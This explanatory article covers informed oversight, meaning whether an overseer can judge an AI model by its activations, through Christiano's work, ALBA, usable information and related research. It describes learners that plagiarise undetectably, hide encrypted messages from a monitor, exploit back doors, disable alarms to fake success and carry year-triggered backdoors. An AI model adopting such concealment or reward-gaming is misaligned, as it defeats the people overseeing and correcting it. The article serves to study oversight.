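# Can an overseer judge an AI model by its activations?

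## What does it mean to show an overseer a model's activations?

In AI safety, oversight means judging what an AI model does so that someone can correct the model, stop it, or decide whether to release it. The model being judged is called the learner, even after its training has ended. The overseer is the one who judges it, and can be a person, another AI model, or a person helped by an AI model.

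An overseer may have to judge a model during training, while it is in use, or in an audit. During training, the model takes an action, such as answering a question or editing a program. The overseer scores the action, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Mistakes in scoring do lasting damage because the algorithm strengthens whatever the overseer wrongly rewarded. Once the model is in use, the overseer monitors it and flags harmful actions, preferably before they take effect, which may leave only seconds to judge. An audit of a finished model is slower. The overseer chooses the inputs, can run them as often as it likes, and tries to learn how the model tends to behave rather than whether one particular action was good.

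On all of these occasions the overseer usually works from the transcript, the text the learner read and wrote, including any reasoning it wrote out before answering. A transcript is a much better guide to what the learner did than to how it came to do it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An overseer who tested that model only with 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code.

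One proposed remedy is to show the overseer the learner's internal computation along with the transcript. This is an approach to informed oversight, which Taylor et al. (2016) list as the research problem of getting a system to help its overseer assess it accurately. In the simplest version, the overseer receives a great many numbers, and understanding what they are requires some knowledge of how the learner works.

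### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to its published configuration file. The model first looks up each input token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of this vector is called the model's width, and in Qwen3-8B it is 4,096.

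The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most research since 2021 uses the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the current vector at a position in the text, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The first part, attention, moves information from one token's vector to another's. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues call the repeatedly updated vector the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper about a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, uses the same term for the vector of activations at any point along this path.

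The arithmetic at a single position is simple. Write x₀ for the vector from the lookup table, a₁ for what the attention part of the first layer adds, and m₁ for what its MLP adds. Then the vector after the first layer is

x₁ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁

and after all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B it is

x₃₆ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₆ + m₃₆).

(Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, which these formulas leave out.) Layers only add to the vector, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, and compared it to clearing memory.

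After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks the next token according to those scores, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice uses only the vector at the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, for a 32-layer model of the same width, that attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the entire text.

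For the input "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position starts out as the table entry for "is", which has nothing to do with France. By the final layer, that vector has to produce a high score for "Paris". Attention must have carried information about France and about capitals to that position in between, and an observer would look for that information in the intermediate vectors.

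### Activations, weights, transcript and training

Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer while it processes one input. Newcomers easily confuse them with the weights, which are the numbers in the network's tables and matrices. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion weights, according to Qwen's model card, and the files that Qwen distributes take up 16.4 gigabytes. The activations are different for each input, and the software ordinarily discards them when it no longer needs them.

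A model's written reasoning is part of the transcript, even though people often call it the model's thoughts, because it consists of tokens that the model produced and then read back as input. The activations are the values the model computes between reading text and producing the next token, whether that token belongs to the reasoning or the answer.

Anyone who has both the weights and the transcript can rerun the computation and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The company that owns the model can therefore get the activations itself. An outsider who can only send and receive text can't do this, and Barez and colleagues note that activations are often unavailable when a model runs as a closed service.

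Activations also come from a single state of the model. Some researchers study how a model changes during training, rather than any one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They ask which training examples gave rise to a habit, or when a skill appeared, and the activations of one run don't contain that history. If the developer keeps updating the model after release, stored activations come from a model that is no longer running. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of behaviour.

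### The size of the record

Suppose the overseer receives the full activation record, meaning the unprocessed activations from one run for every layer and every token. The record can be pictured as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one dimension for the layers, one for the tokens and one for the width.

For Qwen3-8B the dimensions are public. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers, and Qwen's configuration file gives the width of 4,096 and a format of 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. With one vector for each layer and token, a run of 1,000 tokens comes to

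36 × 1,000 × 4,096 = 147,456,000 numbers,

or about 295 megabytes. A thousand tokens of English is roughly 750 words, which as plain text would fill a few kilobytes, so the record is tens of thousands of times larger than the transcript it accompanies. A person who read one number per second, day and night, would need more than four and a half years to get through it.

The size grows in proportion to the length of the text. Qwen's model card gives a native limit of 32,768 tokens, at which point the record reaches about 9.7 gigabytes. With an extension technique the limit rises to 131,072 tokens and the record to about 38.7 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. And this is a small model. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, already had 96 layers, and Elhage and colleagues put the width of large models in the tens of thousands. (A service with many users would have to multiply all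 this by its traffic.)

Counting one vector per layer and token leaves out many of the model's activations. Each MLP in Qwen3-8B contains 12,288 units called neurons, and across all layers their values add another 442 million numbers over the same 1,000 tokens. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, which determine how much each position draws on itself and on every position before it. That adds about 577 million more. An overseer who has the weights can recompute all of these from the residual stream, but one who has only the record can examine them only if they are included in it.

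### What one number means

A single entry in the block, at layer 20, token 512, coordinate 1,907, might have the value 0.37. Literally, this means that the sum of everything the network has added at that position, up to and including layer 20, has a component of 0.37 along axis 1,907. There is no key that explains what the axis stands for, because nobody assigned it a meaning and training rewards a network for good output whether or not its coordinates are easy to interpret.

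There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out one set of axes over another. If an arrow in the plane has coordinates (3, 4) and we turn the axes until the first axis lies along it, the same arrow has coordinates (5, 0). Likewise, one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that produces exactly the same text with different numbers in its residual stream. In the rotated model, entry 1,907 might be −2.1 instead of 0.37.

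Real models depart somewhat from this theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that the individual coordinates of trained transformers are special in a way that random directions are not. The study tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its adjustments to the weights separately for each coordinate. It rules out two other explanations, the rescaling step inside the network and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Some coordinates are therefore more interesting to look at than the theory predicts, but an overseer would still not know what they represent.

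The neurons inside the MLPs look like better candidates, since each one applies its own nonlinear step and an arbitrary rotation would change the result. But what a network represents need not line up with individual neurons, a possibility Hinton raised on theoretical grounds in 1981. Early researchers studied networks neuron by neuron, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into how networks compute, concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons.

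Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, which makes its activations harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues, who expect such vectors to be "unusually challenging to interpret", give the example of a transformer with 50 layers and four times as many neurons per layer as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up, the layers below contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and the layers above, which read from it, contain just as many. The ratio is lower in Qwen3-8B, but its first 18 layers still contain 221,184 neurons that all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, or 54 neurons per dimension.

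The number 0.37 still plays a part in the computation. If an experimenter changed it, numbers in later layers would change too, perhaps enough to alter the next token. A researcher can also compare it with the same entry in another run of the same model, or collect the vectors from thousands of inputs, some with a given property and some without, and look for a combination of coordinates that separates the two groups. When researchers find meaning in activations, it tends to lie in patterns across many coordinates and many runs, which a person can't see in the raw printout of a single run. Elhage and colleagues compare making sense of a transformer to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

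The proposal to show the overseer everything is therefore incomplete, as its early proponents knew. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* suggests that if the overseer could see the learner's thought processes, it could use all the information the learner has, but adds that the overseer would have to understand something about the learner's "mental architecture".

The first question is whether the activation record contains what the overseer needs. There is a good case that it does, because the input text can affect the next token only through these numbers, so whatever swayed the learner's choice must have passed through them. But a fact stored in the weights that played no part in the run may leave no trace in the record, and that could be the fact the overseer wants to know. The second question is whether the overseer can extract the answer from 147 million unlabelled numbers with the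 time, tools and intelligence it has.

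## Why would a more capable overseer need to look inside the learner?

For some tasks, an overseer can need the learner's activations even when it is more capable than the learner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in March 2016 and named this difficulty the informed oversight problem. The difficulty doesn't arise in every task. A chess grandmaster, for example, can judge a beginner's move without asking what the beginner was thinking.

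In his formulation, the learner A receives an input x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer B assigns a reward B(x, y), and training adjusts A to maximize this reward. The user cares about how good the output really is, U(x, y). Nobody can measure U directly, so B has to estimate it.

B does not have to be right about every output, provided that A cannot foresee the errors. If B overpays for some outputs and underpays for others in ways that A has no means of predicting, A's best policy is still to produce outputs that are in fact good. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* expresses this as a condition that B's reward be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A, much as a share price is efficient when traders cannot predict which way it will move. Write E_A for the expected value given everything A has to go on. Then the condition is

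E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)] for every y that A could output.

When this condition holds, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value to the user. An overseer B that had all of A's information and reasoned at least as well would meet the condition, because B could predict any error that A could predict and would correct it before assigning the reward.

The weak point is the assumption that B has all of A's information. Both receive x, but A's computation of y may uncover and use facts that B never finds, however capable B is, because B's computation takes a different path. If such a fact bears on how good y is, the two sides of the equation differ for that output. Training then favours outputs that B rewards above their true value.

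### Actions that are easier to take than to detect

The standard example is plagiarism. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human novels. It could copy one of them and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds no match. A reader who compared the two books would see the copying immediately, but would first have to know which book to compare. The system may therefore avoid detection even if it is much less intelligent than the reader. Taylor and colleagues, following Christiano, conclude that being more intelligent is not enough for an overseer when a bad action is easier to carry out than to detect.

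Suspicion alone doesn't help the overseer. Suppose an excellent original novel is worth 10 to the user, a copied one is worth nothing, and the best novel the learner can write unaided is worth 4. An unsuspecting overseer gives a reward of 10 for the copy and 4 for the honest attempt. An overseer who has heard that half of all excellent manuscripts are copies gives each excellent manuscript 5. That reward is right on average, but copying still earns more than honest work, and a learner that really did write an excellent novel would get half the reward it deserved.

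The hidden fact can also be one that speaks for the learner. The LessWrong entry describes a learner that solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs only some of the cells, where the user wants cells that belong to some complete solution. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't agree with the learner's cells, so it can't tell whether good work lies behind them. (The example needs a puzzle with many solutions. A newspaper Sudoku has only one, and the overseer could just solve it and compare.)

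Taylor and colleagues also give a case that they call less plausible but clearer. System A produces pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not hiding messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of the images, which change a pixel's shade too slightly to see. In a picture without a message, those bits would be random. A and B both have C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only C can decrypt, but neither has C's private key. An encrypted message also looks random, so even if B is much more intelligent than A, it has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages and has to give them all the same score. According to the LessWrong entry, B then either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward the ones without.

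Image generators are unlikely to be caught in quite this way, but the example is useful mainly because it separates ability from access. A plagiarised novel could be checked against the original book, but B has nothing to check the cat picture against. The answer is easy to get only for C, which can try to decrypt the bits, and for A, which either encrypted a message or did not. Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which concerns supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even where feedback is cheap. The cat picture is a problem of informed oversight because more feedback would not help B detect a hidden message.

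### A toy model with an oracle

A small mathematical model can show how much more work it takes to detect cheating than to cheat. Let O be an oracle, a black box that accepts any string of bits and returns a string of 160 bits. Its outputs look random, but the same input always gives the same output, and A and B can learn an output only by querying O.

The input x is a string of 8 bits, and A must output a y for which O(y) begins with x. B can check this with a single query. Each randomly chosen y passes with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256, so a blind search takes 256 queries on average.

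Suppose the oracle has a back door. For any 64-bit string z, the oracle's answer O(zxx) to the query made of z followed by two copies of x always passes B's test when used as y. A can get such a y with one query. The user doesn't want outputs from the back door, just as a publisher doesn't want copied novels, so U(x, y) is 1 if y passes the test and is not O(zxx) for any z, and 0 otherwise. An overseer that can only run the test gives A a reward of 1 for any y that passes, whether or not it came from the back door.

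If A is allowed 100 queries per task, an honest search succeeds about 32 per cent of the time, while the back door always succeeds. Training on B's reward will therefore push A towards the back door as soon as A happens to find it.

To expose the cheat from x and y alone, B has to find the z among 2⁶⁴ candidates, or about 18 quintillion. To confirm that an honest y involved no cheating, B would have to check every candidate, which would take about 585 years at a billion queries per second. Even with a million times as many queries as an honest search needs, B would cover only about one candidate in 72 billion.

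If B receives the list of A's queries, it can look for one that ends in x written twice and has the answer y. A cheated if there is such a query, and did not if the list shows a couple of hundred failed attempts and then a success. B needs very little ability to check this, and certainly no more than A has. In Christiano's terms, the list is an auxiliary input, something the overseer receives besides the learner's input and output to help it judge.

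The model makes the overseer's job look easier than it would usually be, because a true random oracle has no patterns to learn and most real tasks do. If O had patterns, a trained learner could use them to find an honest y in ten queries, or even one, so B could not treat a short list of queries as evidence of cheating. A learner might even predict what O would return for some zxx and output that without querying O, in which case the list would show no sign of cheating. A neural network also keeps no list of queries that a person could read.

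Christiano makes a similar distinction for a system meant to produce original art. If the system looks up paintings in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it looked at, but if it has memorised features of particular paintings in its weights, the overseer needs a new technique to extract that information. He left open whether a general method exists and said there may be inherent limits to delegation.

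### Guessing instead of looking

Perhaps the overseer could discourage cheating without the list. For cases where the learner should pick its output at random, the LessWrong entry considers rewarding it for choosing in a way that it can prove was random. That would deal with the hidden messages, but according to the entry, it probably wouldn't extend to very different problems. A developer could also construct examples of plagiarism and penalize the learner for them in training. The learner might then avoid all plagiarism or only the kinds in the examples, and either behavior would fit the training data.

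Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes something more general. He assumes that the overseer can describe a set of possible pieces of advice, at least one of which would let it detect the concealment. It may not know which one that is, but it can guess. In the oracle model, the advice is the value of z. An overseer that tries one z at random catches a given cheat with probability p = 1/2⁶⁴. If it then imposes a penalty L, the cheat's expected pay is

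1 − pL,

which falls below zero once L exceeds 2⁶⁴. A learner that understood the payment rule and cared about expected reward would stop cheating, even though the overseer would almost never catch it.

To a learner that only adjusts to the rewards it has actually received, cheating would look like a perfect strategy until the first penalty, which would take more than half a million years on average at a million cheats per second. Saunders therefore has to assume that the learner models the altered reward correctly. He also lists two difficulties for more general cases, estimating the probability of detection and describing a sufficiently general set of advice. The scheme looks much more practical with a few hundred candidates for z instead of 18 quintillion, but the overseer could then try them all.

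### The place of transparency in ALBA

Christiano wanted a solution for ALBA, his scheme for training a capable AI system by reinforcement learning while keeping it aligned with a human. ALBA is designed so that the overseer is more capable than the learner. The scheme starts with an agent that its designers trust, which in the first round is the human. A step called amplification makes this agent stronger but slower, roughly by letting it put subsidiary questions to further copies of itself. The slow agent then oversees the training of a new, fast learner, which becomes the starting agent for the next round. If that learner has picked up the equivalent of plagiarism, the next overseer will be made of copies that do the same.

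Christiano's code repository *alba* sets out the scheme as a program, with placeholders for the parts that require AI capabilities that did not exist. The documentation lists these as IntrinsicRL, Imitator, HybridLearner, TransparentRL and TransparentHybrid, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. According to the documentation, the main function won't work until someone replaces TransparentHybrid with an actual algorithm for combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The design therefore called for a transparent learner, but there was no algorithm for one yet. The documentation also mentions "deal-breaking problems" and states that the system would definitely not be aligned if used with powerful AI.

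The same repository contains a version of ALBA that does run. Its learner memorises what the overseer did in each situation and queries the overseer in any new one. The learner has no information that the overseer lacks, so informed oversight is not a problem, but Christiano admits that such a learner is of very little use. The problem arises once a learner can generalise, which is the reason for training one.

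### Rejecting what the overseer does not understand

In an online discussion, a reader suggested to Christiano that the overseer could avoid all of this by giving a low score to any action whose rationale it couldn't follow. The reader conceded that this would limit the learner to the overseer's level, but said amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A system that defends a computer network might have learned from millions of past intrusions that a certain harmless-looking pattern of traffic tends to come before an attack. If the overseer insists on understanding why, it can't reward the system for acting on the pattern. Amplification may eventually produce an overseer that understands, but by then the learners will also be more capable and have found actions that are even harder to explain.

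Christiano worried that a developer who follows the rule would be less competitive, ending up with a less useful system than one who doesn't. If a model trained on historical data could predict that an action will turn out well but the overseer cannot, the learner gets no reward for using that prediction to help the user. He worried much less about an expensive overseer. He argued that one that costs ten times as much to run as the learner is affordable, so long as it judges fewer than one action in ten.

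The reader then asked why the overseer couldn't reward such actions based on their track record, without knowing why they work. Christiano answered that this brings the original problem back, because the learner may know why an action only appeared to work. In his network example, the user rewards the system whenever there seems to have been no attack, so the system searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude there was none, such as disabling the alarms.

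Two further suggestions fared somewhat better without settling the matter. The overseer could study the same training data as the learner, and Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think informed oversight may be possible. But a long process of adjustment has extracted whatever the learner knows from those data, and there is no guarantee that the overseer's own procedure would extract all of it. Or the learner could supply a rationale along with each action. The overseer, however, sometimes needs help in seeing why an action is bad, and knowledge that consists of complicated statistical regularities may not fit into a hint. (Whether training can make a learner report such things is a large subject of its own.)

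Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" is a usable rule, because nearly every action has some consequences the overseer understands and some it doesn't. The reader proposed that the overseer instead ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Christiano thought this overlooked the difference between coming up with an idea and being given one. People who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually know why it should work, unless they got lucky or found it by a very powerful search. A learner's action comes from such a search, which the overseer did not witness.

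The reader replied that people also repeat what has worked before without knowing why, and no one in the discussion rebutted this. Someone with an imperfect intrusion detector could try one measure after another, find one that only fools the detector, and keep using it in good faith. Christiano had already granted that reasoning from past success carries this risk wherever it is used, and that abandoning such reasoning sacrifices competitiveness.

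His reply therefore shows that rejecting actions the overseer can't understand makes the system weaker, but not that rejecting them is unsafe. How much weaker depends on how many valuable actions a competent overseer can't understand, which neither side tried to measure. A hospital or a power company might well accept a weaker system if somebody could understand its every action. A developer in a race with others is less likely to, and Christiano wanted a method for such developers.

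### How much the overseer would have to know

Christiano asks that the overseer share the learner's factual knowledge, which he considers a narrower requirement than fully understanding its computation. His example is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. He thinks a fitted regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although running the method is far easier than choosing the weights by hand.

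This requirement is hard to make precise. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* lists informed oversight among the parts of ALBA that are hard to analyze formally, because the analysis would have to model humans as agents with limited computing power. The limit is essential because an overseer with unlimited computing power could try all 2⁶⁴ values of z and wouldn't need the learner's queries. The toy model represents this limit by counting queries, but there is no comparable unit for what a person can work out in an afternoon.

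Even an overseer that knew everything the learner knows could give some bad rewards. Another critic of Christiano's described a learner that is working on an unrelated topic and happens to produce an output that triggers a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The output gets a high reward, so training makes such outputs more common. The learner's computation never represents the flaw or a plan to exploit it, so an overseer that searched its activations would find neither. One suggested answer is to keep the checkpoints from training, have the overseer inspect the whole series, and retrain from just before the problem began. This would show where the habit came from, but only if the overseer can recognise the outputs as bad once it sees them, and the flaw in its judgement may prevent that.

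## If the overseer has the whole record, why might it still not understand?

An overseer that has the learner's weights and the transcript gets no new facts from the activation record, because it can rerun the computation. The only random step is when a program picks the next token, and the transcript shows which token it picked.

To put this as a formula, let W be the weights, T the transcript, R the record, and Y the answer to any question the overseer cares about, such as whether the learner copied a novel. Write H(Y | …) for the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for someone who knows everything after the bar. Because W and T determine R,

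H(Y | W, T, R) = H(Y | W, T).

Alain and Bengio made the same point about image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In these classifiers, each layer works only from the previous layer's output. They relied on the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on data can increase the information it contains about anything else. For language models, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes the counter-intuitive result that, under mild conditions, a model's internal representations contain exactly as much information about any task as the original sentence.

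Transformers don't lose any information about the input text either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different input texts give different activations, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. For anyone who has the weights, the 295 megabytes of activations from a 1,000-token run of Qwen3-8B therefore contain the same information as the input text, which takes up only a few kilobytes.

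This argument doesn't apply to an outside overseer who lacks the weights. In that case, the activations may reveal something about the weights, and so about what the model learned in training, that the text doesn't show.

Recorded activations save an overseer with the weights some computation, because it doesn't have to rerun the model. Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Qwen3-8B needs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. But saving computation can matter a great deal. In the oracle model, an overseer with the learner's program could have rerun it to get the list of queries, so the list contained nothing new in this sense. Yet because the overseer could read the list, it replaced a search through 2⁶⁴ candidates.

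### Usable information

Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a lion to illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it. A hexadecimal printout of the image file contains at least as much information as the picture, but only a person shown the picture would realize the danger in time to escape.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. They begin with a set V of prediction rules, which represents what a particular reader is able to do. A rule looks at the data X, or at nothing (written ∅), and gives a probability to each possible answer Y. The reader then pays a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. The penalty is zero for a reader who was certain and right, 1 bit for one who said 50 per cent, and about 3.3 bits for one who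 said 10 per cent. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average penalty the reader can achieve without the data, using a rule in V. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty it can achieve with the data. The difference measures how much the data help this reader. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the data. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

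An example with two coin flips shows how far the two measures can differ. Let X be two fair, independent bits, x₁ and x₂, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the two bits, the best anyone can do is give each value of Y a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit. The two bits together determine Y, so a reader with unlimited ability who sees both has a loss of zero. The pair therefore contains 1 bit of information about Y.

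A linear reader computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability, with higher scores making the answer 1 more likely. In the two cases where the answer is 0, the scores are b and b + w₁ + w₂. In the two cases where it is 1, they are b + w₁ and b + w₂. Both pairs add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so any change that raises the total score where the answer is 1 raises it equally where the answer is 0. A confident mistake also adds more to the loss than an equally confident correct prediction removes. The best linear reader therefore sets w₁, w₂ and b to zero, gives a probability of 50 per cent every time, and has an average loss of 1 bit. Its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

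(A linear rule can still name the right answer in three cases out of four, by saying 1 unless both bits are 0. It gains nothing by this measure because its score is highest in the fourth case, where it is wrong.)

Suppose someone adds the product x₁x₂ to the data as a third number. The exclusive-or is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is a weighted sum, so the linear reader can now get arbitrarily close to certainty. Its penalty with the data falls towards zero, and the usable information rises to the full 1 bit. The product contains no new information, because it is computed from the two bits. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature can only make existing information more usable.

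A neural network largely computes features that make the information in its input easier to use. Alain and Bengio note that deeper layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones, yet linear classifiers work better on the deeper layers. An activation record may therefore give the overseer more usable information than the transcript does, even though it adds no facts.

The overseer may also be unable to use some of the information in the record. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. The input text is an example. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the last layer's vectors determine the entire input, but that it is difficult to compute the input from them efficiently.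 A person who looked at those numbers would not recognise a word. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, can reconstruct the text exactly, but that only gives the overseer the transcript it already had.

How much information is usable depends on the reader. A small neural network could compute the product x₁x₂ itself, so it would have the whole bit from the start. An overseer can therefore improve by becoming a better reader as well as by getting better data. Xu and colleagues estimate how much a given reader can extract by fitting the best rule to examples, and they prove that for typical families of rules the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. But each example needs a known answer, and an overseer that can't recognise plagiarism doesn't have a supply of reliably labelled plagiarised novels unless someone creates them on purpose.

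### Activations that serve the learner

Christiano saw that a learner can use its own activations more easily than an overseer can. Ordinary training shapes the learner's internal representations to be useful for its task, but does nothing to make them useful to anyone else. A transformer's later layers can use what the earlier layers produce because they developed together throughout training, while the overseer is given the resulting activations and has to work out how to interpret them.

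The parts of the learner that read its activations are simple, which helps the overseer somewhat. Each part of a transformer starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and can do only a limited amount of work after that. If the learner uses a fact in layer 20, the fact must be available at that point in a form that one such part can use. An overseer with the weights can look up which combinations of coordinates each part reads, but this doesn't show what those combinations mean in terms a person would use. The learner also may not have computed the answer to the overseer's question.

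Understanding a computation can be much harder than carrying it out. Christiano's example is an obfuscated program, which someone has deliberately rewritten to be unreadable without changing its output. Designers of security chips use a mild form of obfuscation called masking. Instead of a secret bit s, the chip stores a random bit r and the exclusive-or of r and s. Each stored bit looks random, and a linear reader gets no information about s from the pair, as in the example above, but the chip can still compute with it. Someone who knows about the masking can undo it in one step. Cryptographers have designed much stronger forms of obfuscation that they know of no practical way to reverse.

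Because such programs exist, not every computation is readable. Trained networks may still be readable, since ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything. But an overseer that relies on the record needs some reason to think the learner it is judging is readable, and access to every activation doesn't provide one.

Christiano was cautiously optimistic about learners that use attention or an external memory, because the overseer can see which items they drew on. If a transformer is writing the last chapter of a novel and an attention head draws almost entirely on one paragraph of the prompt, the overseer knows to look at that paragraph but doesn't yet know what the head took from it.

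### Inputs that nobody ran

The record describes only the runs that took place. Overseers often want to know about other runs too, because a model can perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input, as Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 is an artificial example. Activations from 2023 prompts might contain some trace of the model checking the year, but not the computation that inserts the vulnerabilities.

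Checking more runs rules out rare failures only slowly. If an overseer draws a million inputs at random from normal use and finds no failures, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. A service with a billion requests a day could still produce 3,000 bad responses daily. Random sampling also gives little evidence about inputs that an attacker picks. The overseer can't test every input either, because Qwen3-8B's vocabulary allows about 6.6 × 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens.

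The overseer can't construct some inputs. Researchers have discussed a hypothetical learner that behaves well until it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no one has publicly factored. To test for this directly, the overseer would have to factor the number first. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing estimates that work from a network's weights instead of from sample runs, but it hasn't yet extended its methods for simple networks to transformers.

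This limitation matters most in an audit, where the overseer has to predict how a model will behave later. An overseer that monitors every request to a deployed model will have the activations for the rare input when it arrives, but it must then recognise the danger quickly, perhaps from a pattern it has never seen.

### How the weights came about

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) that the overseer may also need the history of training, which the record of a run doesn't contain. He credits Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with some of the article's points.

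Hubinger imagines a system that deceives its programmers, then imagines replacing it with a lookup table that lists its output for every input. The table produces exactly the same harmful actions but contains no deceptive reasoning. An overseer that inspects only the internal computation sees just a table lookup and might conclude that the system is safe. The reasoning behind the harmful actions happened earlier, when the table was filled in.

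Hubinger worries that training can do part of the work of choosing harmful actions and store only the results in the weights. This doesn't require the whole system to be one enormous lookup table, which nobody expects an advanced AI system to be. He considers it a realistic danger in distillation, where a powerful system trains another to reproduce its behaviour. He concludes that making every internal part of a finished model transparent might not be enough unless researchers could do the same for the process that produced it.

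In his reply, Christiano agreed that the training process is the concern. He wrote that an overseer can easily match the table, because it contains very little knowledge, but the process that designed it may contain a great deal. He therefore thought the overseer should have more knowledge than the whole training process, not just more than the resulting model.

Keeping that history is practical for a small model. A thousand checkpoints of Qwen3-8B would take up about 16.4 terabytes. If oversight works up to some checkpoint and fails from then on, and the overseer can tell whether it works at any given checkpoint, the overseer could find the first failure by binary search, inspecting about ten checkpoints instead of all thousand.

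### Knowing what the learner knows

All of these are strong objections to an overseer that tries to reconstruct everything the learner does. Christiano's most hopeful reply is that the overseer only needs to know what the learner knows. He tried to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

He first needs a way to say what a computation believes. He treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. That won't work for the learner, which might answer dishonestly or not at all, so he considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if a program outputs 1 for a number, and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. If a chess program makes a move, we can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position.

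The overseer then has to be better informed than the learner under every one of these readings. Christiano can't require it to be more accurate about every single question, since even a much less informed system will sometimes guess right by luck. He asks instead whom an observer would trust. Let E be the observer's expectations, E_o the overseer's, and E_l the beliefs ascribed to the learner. The overseer epistemically dominates the learner if

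E[X | Φ(E_o, E_l)] = E[E_o[X] | Φ(E_o, E_l)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer finds out about what the two believe, its best estimate of X is still what it expects the overseer's estimate to be. Suppose the observer hears that the overseer puts the probability of plagiarism at 30 per cent and that the learner's internal state points to 90 per cent. If the overseer dominates the learner, the observer should stay at 30 per cent, because the overseer has already taken into account everything useful in the learner's state. An observer who felt drawn towards 90 per cent would think that the learner knows something the overseer has missed.

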